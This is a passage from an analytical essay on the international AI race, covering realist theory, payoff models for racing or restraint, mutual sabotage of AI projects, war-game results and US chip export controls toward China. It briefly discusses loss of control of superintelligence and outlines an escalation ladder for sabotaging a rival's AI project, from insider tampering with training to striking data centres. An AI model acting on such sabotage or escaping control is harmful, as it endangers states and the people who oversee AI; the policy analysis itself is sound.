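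## How fear of a rival's lead produces racing or preventive attack

Balancing is slow. China took decades to build up its strength, and Waltz would not say how long a new balance should take to form. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage within a few years can't wait that long. It can race to gain that advantage first, or it can attack preventively, using force or sabotage to stop the rival before it becomes too strong. A preventive attack would be the harshest punishment for the leading state, and it could come before that state's bid for dominance had succeeded.

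### Why racing could defeat its own purpose

Fear can make a government race even when it knows that racing is dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which would put human survival at stake. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and it considers being at China's mercy just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20.

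Katzke and Futerman think this reasoning leaves out much of the danger. For the sake of argument, they grant that superintelligence would be decisive and that states are well informed, fairly rational and concerned above all with survival. They then argue that to win the race, a state would have to overcome attack by its rivals, loss of control, and a seizure of power at home.

If superintelligence could undo nuclear deterrence, China and Russia would have as much reason to fear an American project as Americans have to fear a Chinese one. They might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres or chip factories, gambling that the United States would not respond with nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of this. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have little reason to race.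 The United States might keep its project secret, but the project would need conspicuous amounts of electricity, chips and staff. Or the rivals might believe they could win the race, which would require it to be close.

A wide lead gives rivals more reason to attack, while a race close enough to reassure them leaves no time to spare. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down near the end of the race and use part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also object that he assumed Washington would treat safety as an important goal once it was ahead.

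The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous. A system that could overpower the world's strongest armies could also overpower the state that built it. To be decisive, it would probably have to improve too fast for rivals to keep up, which would leave little time to develop safeguards. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with the work. That may be true of technical problems, but better models don't make legislatures or diplomats work much faster, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that many of the risks also need political solutions, such as an agreement that would give the loser of the race less reason to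 start a war.

Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as over foreign states, which would make a coup far easier. This is a strong objection to Americans who want to race to protect democracy, but it doesn't follow from realist assumptions. A state could survive and dominate all others under a dictator, and structural realists have little to say about what kind of government a state has. So for a state that cares only about survival, the reasons not to race are the risks of attack and loss of control.

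### The trust dilemma

Supporters of racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side races only because it fears that the other will. This is Jervis's stag hunt with racing in place of arming.

In a made-up example, each state scores 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone scores 3, and one that holds back alone scores 0. If the other state holds back with probability *p*, holding back scores 4*p* on average and racing scores 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is above one half. Neither state needs to be certain of the other's restraint, so inspections that sometimes miss cheating could still give both enough confidence to hold back.

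If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the average value of racing becomes 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, which is always one point more than holding back. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and a self-interested state will race however much it trusts its rival.

Offensive and defensive realists disagree about the score for dominance. Both can accept that a shared race is worse than shared restraint and that holding back alone is worst. But Mearsheimer thinks a hegemon is the safest state, which suggests a score of 5, while Waltz thinks dominance makes enemies, which suggests 3. Katzke and Futerman explicitly assume defensive realism, so an offensive realist could accept much of their argument and still want to race.

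An offensive realist would still have to consider the chance that a bid for dominance fails. Suppose dominance is worth 6 and failure is worth 0. If a state racing alone has a 70 percent chance of avoiding a successful attack, and then the same chance of keeping control of its AI, racing alone is worth 6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 2.9. If both chances are 90 percent, it is worth about 4.9. Offensive and defensive realists could therefore agree on the value of hegemony and still give different advice, because they disagree about the risks of AI.

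Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use payoffs to argue against racing. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, lower the value of a shared race because of its risks, and lower the value of racing alone because winning may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with their revised payoffs, racing alone is worth as much as shared restraint, so racing still never does worse than restraint. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore race. The table shows how much trust each set of payoffs requires.

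| Payoffs | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Chance that the rival holds back must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Above 1 in 9 |
| First example above | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Above 1 in 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100 percent, and then it is a tie |
| Second example above | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

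Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on their exact numbers. Their better argument is that a state's own choice affects what its rival does. If the rival holds back with 60 percent probability when the first state does, but with only 10 percent probability when the first state races, then with their payoffs from the table, holding back is worth 1.8 and racing 1.2. It is hard to know whether a real rival would respond like this, and a government that guesses wrong ends up with the worst outcome.

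### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that rivals would let a bid for AI dominance succeed. They argue that a superintelligence threatens other states' survival whether its builder controls it or loses control of it, so those states will disable the project before it is finished. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and claim that the AI superpowers are already in it.

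A state could begin by spying on the rival's developers. Hackers or corrupt insiders could then quietly sabotage training so that the model turned out worse than expected. If that failed, the attacker could openly disrupt the data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that the leading state could protect itself. Burying a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage the project.

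If they are right, Waltz's warning applies especially strongly to AI. Defeating Napoleon took several great powers, each tempted to leave the fighting to the others, whereas a single capable saboteur might be enough to stop an AI project. States could still pass the buck, since each would prefer that another risk retaliation, but they would not need a coalition.

Detection is harder than this account suggests. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't see what it is training. Suppose, with invented figures, that one of 100 large data centres is being used in a bid for dominance. Intelligence agencies have a 90 percent chance of recognising it, but they also wrongly suspect 5 percent of the others. On average, they will suspect about five innocent data centres, and fewer than one in six of their suspicions will be right. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems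 that would report only whether a site was complying. Inspections would help less if developers no longer needed giant data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to remove that need eventually, so they think sabotage could delay dangerous AI but not prevent it permanently.

The threat of sabotage can deter the leader only if the leader also recognises sabotage when it happens. Training often goes wrong anyway, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider useful cover for an attacker. But a government that blames a poor model on a software bug will fix the bug and carry on. If it suspects sabotage, it may blame the wrong country.

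Covert methods such as cyberattack may also stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even states at war have seldom done severe, targeted damage by cyberattack. AI developers may also use their own models to repair weaknesses in their defences. A rival would then have to choose between accepting the other state's lead and firing missiles at a nuclear power. If it attacked a data centre because it was mistaken about what was being trained there, it could start a war over a threat that did not exist.

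It is also unclear how far a leader could go before others attacked. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI often improves in small steps. A rival that tolerates a four-month lead will probably tolerate a five-month one, so the leader can keep advancing in steps that each seem too small to justify a war. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which have no clear test of success. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the main governments must already believe in mutual sabotage for it to work. Nuclear deterrence has a similar requirement, but every government knows what a nuclear weapon does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study, because a race could also lead to nuclear war and they can't say whether racing or deterrence is more dangerous.

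### Why a preventive attack is unlikely

*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* argues that AI is unlikely to cause a major war. Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller and two colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, wrote the article in 2025. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller explains that competition over AI would lead to war only if it gave leaders a motive to use force and they then decided that force was worth the losses and risks. He thinks people debating the issue often concentrate on the motive and neglect the decision.

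China may not even have a motive to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let the Americans reach human-level AI first, because they expect to copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case, they would prioritize spying on American laboratories, and bombing them would be counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. Waiting to copy is a plausible strategy because China has stayed within months of the American frontier, but it would look much riskier if the gap began to widen quickly.

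Rendall and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and nobody knows whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme. Citing work by Burdette and another RAND researcher, Hiwot Demelash, Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either of the two leading countries, both nuclear-armed, going to war with the other over an activity that looks harmless.

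Governments have mostly been cautious about attacking other great powers' nuclear programmes too. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, but the United States let its nuclear monopoly end in 1949. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but they did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Some weaker states, none of which had nuclear weapons, have been attacked. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. Force did not always stop the pursuit of nuclear weapons. Iraq responded to the 1981 attack with a larger, secret weapons programme.

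These cases are an imperfect guide to AI. A Chinese bomb allowed China to retaliate against the United States but not to disarm it. A superintelligence that could disarm a state's rivals would give them a much stronger reason to attack. The nuclear cases also include successful sabotage short of open war. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium.

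A rough calculation shows why sabotage is more likely than open attack. Suppose a government thinks nuclear war would be as bad as domination by its rival, and that missile strikes would have a 50 percent chance of stopping the rival's project and a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. The strikes would halve the risk of domination, so they would be worth it only if that risk were above 20 percent. If sabotage were just as likely to succeed but had only a 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, the threshold would drop to 2 percent. Both thresholds would be higher if the attack only delayed the project.

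Leaders would make this calculation using their own estimates, and Mueller thinks their beliefs about AI matter more than what it can actually do. He adds that the leading state might also attack, to preserve its advantage. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that governments will sometimes risk nuclear war. They think a preventive attack would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself at an accelerating rate. They also worry that an AI race could make a crisis in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

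If a preventive attack is as unlikely as the RAND researchers think, racing becomes more attractive. In the earlier example, a state with a 70 percent chance of avoiding a successful attack and a 70 percent chance of keeping control of its AI had an expected payoff of about 2.9 from racing alone. If it knew nobody would attack, its expected payoff would be 4.2, slightly more than the 4 it got from shared restraint. Fear of attack can therefore help prevent a race, even though an actual attack might start a war.

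### What happened in the war games

No government has actually faced this decision, so researchers have asked people to act it out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams played the US and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose policies and divided up their research effort, and a facilitator decided the results, sometimes with dice.

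In "quite a few games", the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from obtaining the most advanced AI. Theft of models or research secrets was even more common. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and they often broke these agreements. No team delayed using its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game.

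Katzke and Futerman cite the games to support their view that a state falling behind might attack, but the games are weak evidence about real governments. The three facilitators had helped design the game, and they relied heavily on memory, with written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They did not report how many games included an attack. Most players were young, educated people in Europe and North America, so those playing Chinese leaders were usually guessing how a foreign government would behave. The designers also wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and they deliberately set a fast pace of progress in the game.

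The game's rules also assumed much of what is in dispute. The final level of AI could transform society, and each team had victory conditions, so players had reason to think that falling behind would be disastrous. They also knew that nobody would die if they attacked. The results are better evidence of what people may do once they believe a rival is about to win than of how likely governments are to believe it.

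### Whether any state has done this

There seems to be no public case of a state attacking or sabotaging a rival's AI project to stop the rival from gaining a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues still treated such an attack as hypothetical in October 2026. But covert sabotage might look like a technical failure, so a state may have tried it without being detected.

Some milder measures have a similar purpose. American controls on chip exports are meant to slow China down without force or sabotage. Companies have accused competitors of using their models' outputs to train rival models, a practice that helps a follower catch up without stopping the leader.

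The lack of attacks does not yet refute Hendrycks and colleagues, because no state has come close to a decisive lead and rivals have had little reason to risk an attack. But it does count against treating mutual sabotage as an established fact. A better test would come if one state openly approached a decisive lead. If its rivals understood this and still did nothing, the claim that they would sabotage any bid for AI dominance would be wrong.

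## Whether the United States seeks AI dominance

The United States is the most telling case for comparing offensive and defensive realism, because only offensive realists expect the leader in AI to keep widening its lead. American officials mostly talk like offensive realists. Yet since 2025 they have approved sales of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Chinese companies.

### Stated aims

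In January 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order that made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published in July, opens with his statement that the country must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a press release from the next day, the White House announced a new era of AI dominance.

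The plan's reasoning is more commercial than this language suggests. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect most of the economic and military benefits. A country could achieve that and still face rivals with excellent AI of their own. It would have the kind of hegemony over markets that Levy and Thompson associate with sea powers, but rivals might still be able to offset its lead.

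A few months later, the administration wrote in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) that the United States "rejects the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself" but must stop others from dominating the world and, in some cases, their own regions. It also insisted on American preeminence in the Western Hemisphere. Mearsheimer expects almost exactly this from a regional hegemon, though the administration called its policy "realistic without being 'realist'". The vital interests it listed for the country include making sure that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, "drive the world forward".

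The most careful statement came in August 2026, in the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which Congress requires after each national security strategy. It sets a goal of "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in military AI. It calls for the United States to lead in AI partly so that a breakthrough elsewhere doesn't take the country by surprise. It also warns against contests in which a capable rival can counter American moves with less effort. Competition over AI models may be such a contest, since China has kept close with far less computing power, but the strategy still makes AI a priority. Apart from a few references to "battlefield dominance", much of the strategy is consistent with defensive realism.

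American documents have been harder to interpret since September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The government now says on its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that the country is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win. The order changed the government's vocabulary but not its goals. Some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

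### Chip controls from 2022 to early 2025

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, gave a speech that fits Mearsheimer's argument that great powers seek dominance. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in advanced chips it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, required licences to sell the best AI chips to China and made clear that it would usually refuse them. It also restricted the equipment for making such chips.

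The bureau scores a chip by multiplying how many trillion operations it can do each second by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 does about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 5,000, just above the limit of 4,800. At first the limit applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips very quickly, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the modified chips, the A800 and H800, for about a year. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection-speed test, which stopped those sales. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has plenty of fast memory, so it is good at running models that have already been trained.

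The rule's official purpose was narrower than the one Sullivan gave. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that it wanted to restrict China's access to technologies that China could use to modernise its armed forces in threatening ways. A defensive realist could accept that aim. But hospitals, chatbot companies and armies use the same chips, so a rule aimed at the army limits nearly every AI developer in China.

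The bureau issued two more rules before the Biden administration left office. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In January 2025, the bureau tried to regulate the spread of AI chips worldwide. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, this rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, but most other countries, including Poland, a NATO member, faced limits. American cloud companies that wanted a general permit to build abroad had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States.

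The rule was the closest Washington has come to acting as Mearsheimer would expect of a state that saw a chance of global hegemony, because it would have preserved the American lead over friends as well as rivals. The Trump administration dropped it on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The same day, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported, the bureau warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American export law. The administration still wanted to hold back Chinese chips, but preferred to sell American ones to third countries rather than ration them.

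### Selling chips to a rival

The United States changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, and three months later it told the company that they could resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. On 8 December Trump announced that he would allow sales of much more powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

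| Chip | Approximate score | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | Legal until April 2025; licences available again from July 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | Presumed refusal until January 2026, then case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | Same as the H200 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Presumed refusal |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the December decision into effect in January. Chips became eligible if they scored below 21,000, a limit more than four times that of 2022. The seller must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. China may receive at most half as many of any chip as customers in the United States have. The bureau wrote that it wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities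 "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States".

That aim is far more modest than "as large of a lead as possible". Suppose, hypothetically, that the United States adds 100 units of computing power in a year, 20 of them in H200s, while China adds 14 without imports. The United States adds about seven times as much as China. If China also buys the 10 units of H200s that the cap allows, it adds 24, and the United States adds only about four times as much. The rule's conditions would permit this because the United States would still be ahead.

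In *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), ABC News reported a congressional finding that by 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved 879,868 of these chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, had told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The bureau approved more than four times that number, including 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. Approvals on this scale are hard to reconcile with the reason the bureau gave for its controls in 2023. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales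 faster.

Nvidia described its H200 shipments as limited, however, and said in November 2026 that they had stopped even though it still had approvals.

By then the administration was tightening the rules again. Chinese companies had been renting the newest American chips in other countries' data centres, which the existing controls did little to prevent. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) also describes a possible eighteen-month gap in which foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. The bureau stated on 31 May that such sales needed a licence, and officials disputed that there had been a gap.

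The rule on renting came in November, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal that drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that sells computing power to Chinese firms. A data centre anywhere now needs a licence for advanced American chips if it provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule's stated purpose, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. The bureau did not mention military modernisation in that passage, and was now trying to slow down Chinese AI itself. Four days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions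 on older Nvidia chips were necessary.

The resulting policy is to bar China from buying or renting the newest chips and to consider selling it the previous generation. Sullivan had called that approach out of date in 2022.

Offensive realists have trouble explaining the sales, because refusing them would have cost the United States little. If all 879,868 chips had sold for $30,000 each, the revenue would have been about $26 billion, or less than 0.1 percent of an economy of about $30 trillion. A state that put its security first would surely give up that much to keep a rival short of computing power. Offensive realists could answer that refusing would have hurt the United States in other ways, since China had restricted exports of rare earths that American industry needs. That is a fair point about the trade truce of late 2025, but it does not explain why officials defended the sales as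 good strategy in their own right.

### Whether sales keep China dependent

The officials mainly argued that chip sales would make China dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese programmers who write for Nvidia's software find it hard to switch to Huawei's chips. Every Nvidia sale also takes a customer from Huawei, which needs revenue and feedback to improve, and gives Nvidia more money for research. If this strategy works, an offensive realist could support the sales as a way to weaken a rival in the long run.

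Some evidence supports the first step. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. The requests for 3.4 million chips also suggest that Chinese companies still wanted American chips when they could get them.

Whether keeping China dependent on imports works depends on how much they slow the growth of its own industry. Suppose China makes 10 units of computing power in the first year and, without imports, doubles its output every year. If it can import 30 units a year, its own output grows by only 50 percent a year. After four years, China has about 201 units in total with imports and 150 without, so the sales have helped it. After five years, it has about 282 with imports and 310 without, so the policy has begun to work. But if imports reduce the growth of its output only from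 100 percent a year to 90, China has about 414 units after five years, far more than it would have without imports.

The second case seems more likely. China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before the controls, and its government has discouraged companies from relying on Nvidia even when the United States allowed sales. US policy has also given customers reason to expect supply to stop, which would lead most of them to keep paying for an alternative. The United States stopped sales of the H20 and then allowed them again within three months, and it raised and lowered the limits on stronger chips within two years.

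A chip supplier also has less leverage than an oil supplier. If Washington cut China off from the next generation of chips, China could go on for years using the ones it had already bought. Renting out chips would give Washington more control, since an American cloud company can close an account in minutes, but the November rule restricts renting out the newest ones.

Even on favourable assumptions, making a rival dependent on US chips would take a long time to bring benefits. An official who expected superintelligence to give someone a decisive strategic advantage within five years would be unlikely to sell a rival chips now in the hope of weakening it later. The sales suggest that the people who approved them either did not expect this or did not base their decisions on it.

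### Exporting American AI

The administration has been more consistent about selling AI to everyone else. The law firm Katten notes that exports to friendly countries are among the Action Plan's main policies. The plan warns that countries unable to buy American AI would turn to China. On the day of its release, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an export programme, in which groups of American companies propose packages of chips, models, software and security measures that federal agencies can help to finance. In November 2025 the department also authorised the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

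An offensive realist would see this as an attempt to keep other states out of China's sphere of influence. A defensive realist might see it as a leader making its strength less alarming by sharing the benefits, much as American aid did in Europe after 1945. The effort best fits Levy and Thompson's description of a sea power, because the aim is to win customers.

The programme is also in tension with the controls. In its November press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau repeated that it wanted the whole world to adopt American technology. Yet the rule it announced requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all markets an exporter would want. Morrison Foerster notes that buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.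 An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. This resembles Britain's control of coaling stations and telegraph cables, since foreigners may use the infrastructure but Americans own it.

### Public money and superintelligence

There is no public evidence that the American government runs or funds a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI, though a commission that advises Congress on China recommended in November 2024 that Congress fund one. If the government wanted a decisive lead above all else, one might expect it to build superintelligence itself, as it built the atomic bomb.

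The nearest thing is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a scientific platform, and its purpose is to apply AI to research in fields such as energy and materials. By July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). The total reached 297 projects in October, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026). Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). So the government is mostly using the companies' models here, not competing with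 them to build models.

Military spending on AI shows a similar division of labour. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop uses of AI for national security. The combined maximum of $800 million is less than 0.1% of annual defence spending. The Pentagon requested far more for autonomous weapons in fiscal year 2026: $13.4 billion, mostly for drones. Both versions of realism expect a great power to buy useful weapons, so this spending provides little evidence for one over the other.

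At its peak, the Manhattan Project used about 0.4 percent of annual American output, equivalent to around $120 billion today. The Genesis Mission is tiny by comparison. But private investors put more than twice that $120 billion into American AI in the latest year Stanford counted, and several of the companies they fund say they want to build superintelligence. The lack of a state project on that scale is therefore poor evidence of restraint. Washington can leave the race to companies and help them by speeding up permits for data centres, which Trump ordered in July 2025.

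It is better evidence about what the government believes. A state that thought superintelligence could disarm every rival would probably not leave it in private hands for long. In its August 2026 strategy, the government mentions human-level AI only briefly, as a possible source of "fundamentally new opportunities and threats", and asks agencies to keep assessing such technologies. Trump was relaxed about it in December, when he said of AI that "sometimes it might be too super". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting American AI policy. The analogies have certainly influenced how officials talk, but so far they have influenced budgets less.

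### What the controls have done to China

The controls clearly reduced Nvidia's business in China. Nvidia says China used to provide 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. That share fell to around 5 percent in the quarter after the October 2023 rule, but sales recovered when Nvidia began selling the H20 there. In October 2025, after the United States had halted H20 sales and China had put pressure on buyers, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

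Smuggling has offset some of the loss. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. The range is too wide to support much more than the conclusion that smuggling is a serious problem.

Since 2022 the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China, by Bogaart and colleagues' figures, but export controls account for only part of the gap. Private investment in AI in 2024 was nearly twelve times as large in the United States as in China, so American companies would have bought far more chips anyway. Still, Chinese developers say that the shortage is real. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been.

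The effect on models is much harder to see, since the best Chinese ones have stayed within months of the American frontier for almost the whole period of the controls. If the aim was to keep the best Chinese models years behind, the controls have failed. DeepSeek's success in late 2024 is weaker evidence of that failure than it seemed at the time, because the company reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to exploit the weakness in the 2022 rule. China might have drawn level or gone ahead without the controls, but nobody can measure how likely that was.

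The controls may do more to limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run. This effect takes time because the chips China bought before each rule keep running for years. The 2026 approvals then loosened this limit, to the extent that companies delivered the chips.

### How large a lead Washington wants

On this record, the United States wants to stay ahead of China but has not settled how far ahead. The Biden and Trump administrations have both tried to keep the newest chips from China and wanted American companies to lead the world, but almost everything else about the policy has changed. The Biden administration moved towards seeking the largest possible lead and ended with a plan to ration chips worldwide. The Trump administration talks about dominance more freely, but in January 2026 it adopted a rule whose stated condition was only that China should not overtake the United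 States.

The administration was also divided. The bureau is part of the Commerce Department, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule. Days earlier, Bessent had said he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* links the rule's timing to Huang's resignation. A rule that depended on a corporate scandal does not look like part of a long-planned bid for hegemony, and company lobbying probably explains some of the earlier sales.

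Mearsheimer could point out that a state may seek dominance clumsily. The United States has kept its large advantage in computing power, it is still closing gaps in its controls, and its companies are spending more on AI than any government ever spent on a weapon. He also argues that no state can know how large a lead is safe, and American policy since 2022 looks like that of a government that doesn't know. But he expects such a government to take the larger lead when it can afford to. Refusing the H200 sales in 2026 would have cost Washington a small fraction of its income, but it allowed them and charged a fee.

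Allowing the sales does not make the United States a defensive realist power, because none of the officials who defended them argued that too large a lead would frighten China or drive other states together. They wanted revenue and customers, and they thought selling would help American companies win. An observer in Beijing who read the Action Plan and the November rule would have good reason to conclude that Washington was seeking dominance, regardless of what it licensed.

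## How China and other states respond to American AI power

Defensive realists would expect Chinese leaders to resist if they think Washington is seeking dominance in AI, and China has resisted. Its government is spending heavily to make its own chips, and it has used its control over rare earth supplies to make Washington back down in a trade dispute. Most other governments, by contrast, want American chips and models, and many have joined a supply-chain group led by the United States.

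### China's drive for its own chips

Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that China has a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make nearly everything its chip industry needs. China had aimed to lead the world in chips since 2014, but Chan thinks two sets of American measures made the effort urgent. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese company TSMC from making chips for Huawei and kept the Dutch company ASML's most advanced machines out of China. The Biden administration then restricted AI chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023.

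Chan's history only partly fits Waltz's theory. Waltz thought a state provokes resistance by having too much power, but China reacted most strongly when the United States used its power to hold China back. Before 2023, Nvidia supplied at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market, and Chinese companies seemed content to depend on it.

By 2025 Chinese companies had 41 percent of that market, and Huawei made about half of those sales. Chan reports that Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026 and that another Chinese company, Cambricon, plans to deliver 500,000. Huawei's target is almost four times the 200,000 chips that American officials had estimated as its limit for 2025.

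Each Chinese chip is still much weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei links more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system has 384 chips, compared with 72 in a comparable Nvidia system. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's system did about 1.7 times as much computing but used nearly four times as much electricity. That is about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of computing.

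China can absorb this waste more easily than most countries. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and in 2024 it added about 360 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity, while a large AI data centre uses about one gigawatt. An article in American Affairs describes how the Chinese state organises and subsidises data centres and gives companies vouchers for computing, whereas American developers struggle with rules on power plants and transmission lines.

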